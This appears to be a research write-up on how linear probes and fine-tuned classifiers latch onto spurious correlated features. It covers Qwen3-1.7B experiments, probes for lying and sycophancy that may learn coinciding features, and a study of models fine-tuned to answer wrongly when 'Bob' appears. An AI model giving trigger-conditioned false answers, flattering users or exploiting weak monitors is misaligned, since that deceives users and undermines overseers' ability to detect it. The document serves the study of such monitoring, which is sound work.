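When two features coincide perfectly in the training data, the labels don't determine which one a classifier learns. For example, all the code in a dataset might come with Spanish text while all the prose is in English. Experiments in 2026 on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, covered 1,326 such pairings, drawn from 37 text features. The experimenter trained linear probes and fully fine-tuned classifiers on the confounded data, then tested them on the missing combinations, such as Spanish prose. When each feature was assigned a single strength, probes learned the stronger feature in 96.5% of held-out pairings and fine-tuned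 classifiers did so in 92.4%. A feature's strength for a probe was roughly how far it moved the average activation, which fits the argument that heads favour strong directions. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features, so a probe meant to detect them could easily learn a coinciding feature instead.

Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned classifier towards it but hardly moved the probe. An AI system ran most of these experiments. The experimenter thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but put the chance that the overall account is right at about 80%.

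In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, usually still predicted the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training set. This is good evidence that the correct answer can remain linearly readable from a model's activations when its output is wrong. It is weaker evidence about a probe whose own labels contain Bob's errors, because training would push that probe to reproduce them.

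High accuracy on familiar data can hide the problem. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes for a concept often score well while relying heavily on features that merely correlate with it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### Data that would reveal the problem

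A head can only reweight what is linearly present in the features, and it cannot detect label errors that agree with the encoder's bias. If annotators labelled every cow on sand a camel, the dataset would be identical to a correctly labelled one in which "camel" means "large animal on sand", so every training method would treat the two alike. Li and Cai's theorem on weak supervisors relies on this kind of ambiguity.

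Salman and colleagues tested for bias without labels by adding a suspected cue to test images and counting how often the prediction changed. The same test works with a pasted object or a new background, but it measures reliance only on cues the tester already suspects. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to search for unknown cues, which ranks concepts inside a frozen network by how they would have to change to correct its mistakes. This method needs only class labels on a held-out set, but it assumes they are correct. If they share the annotators' errors, it will miss the network's mistakes on images where the cue conflicts with the true class.

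The most useful data are correctly labelled examples in which the suspected cue and the class disagree, and only a few are needed. In the two-feature example, accuracy on conflicting images was 57%, against 92% for a head that ignores the background. With 50 such images, the standard error of the lower figure is about seven points, so the difference would be obvious. Finding the images can take the most work. The smallest group in the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds on land, has 56 of 4,795 images, so someone labelling images at random would need to check about 4,300 to get 50 of them. Searching specifically for waterbirds on land takes much less work.

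The training set can also include such examples. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) did this for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. In 29% of their non-sycophantic examples, the assistant agrees with a user who is right. These replies read like sycophantic ones, so a probe that had learned only to detect agreement would misclassify them.
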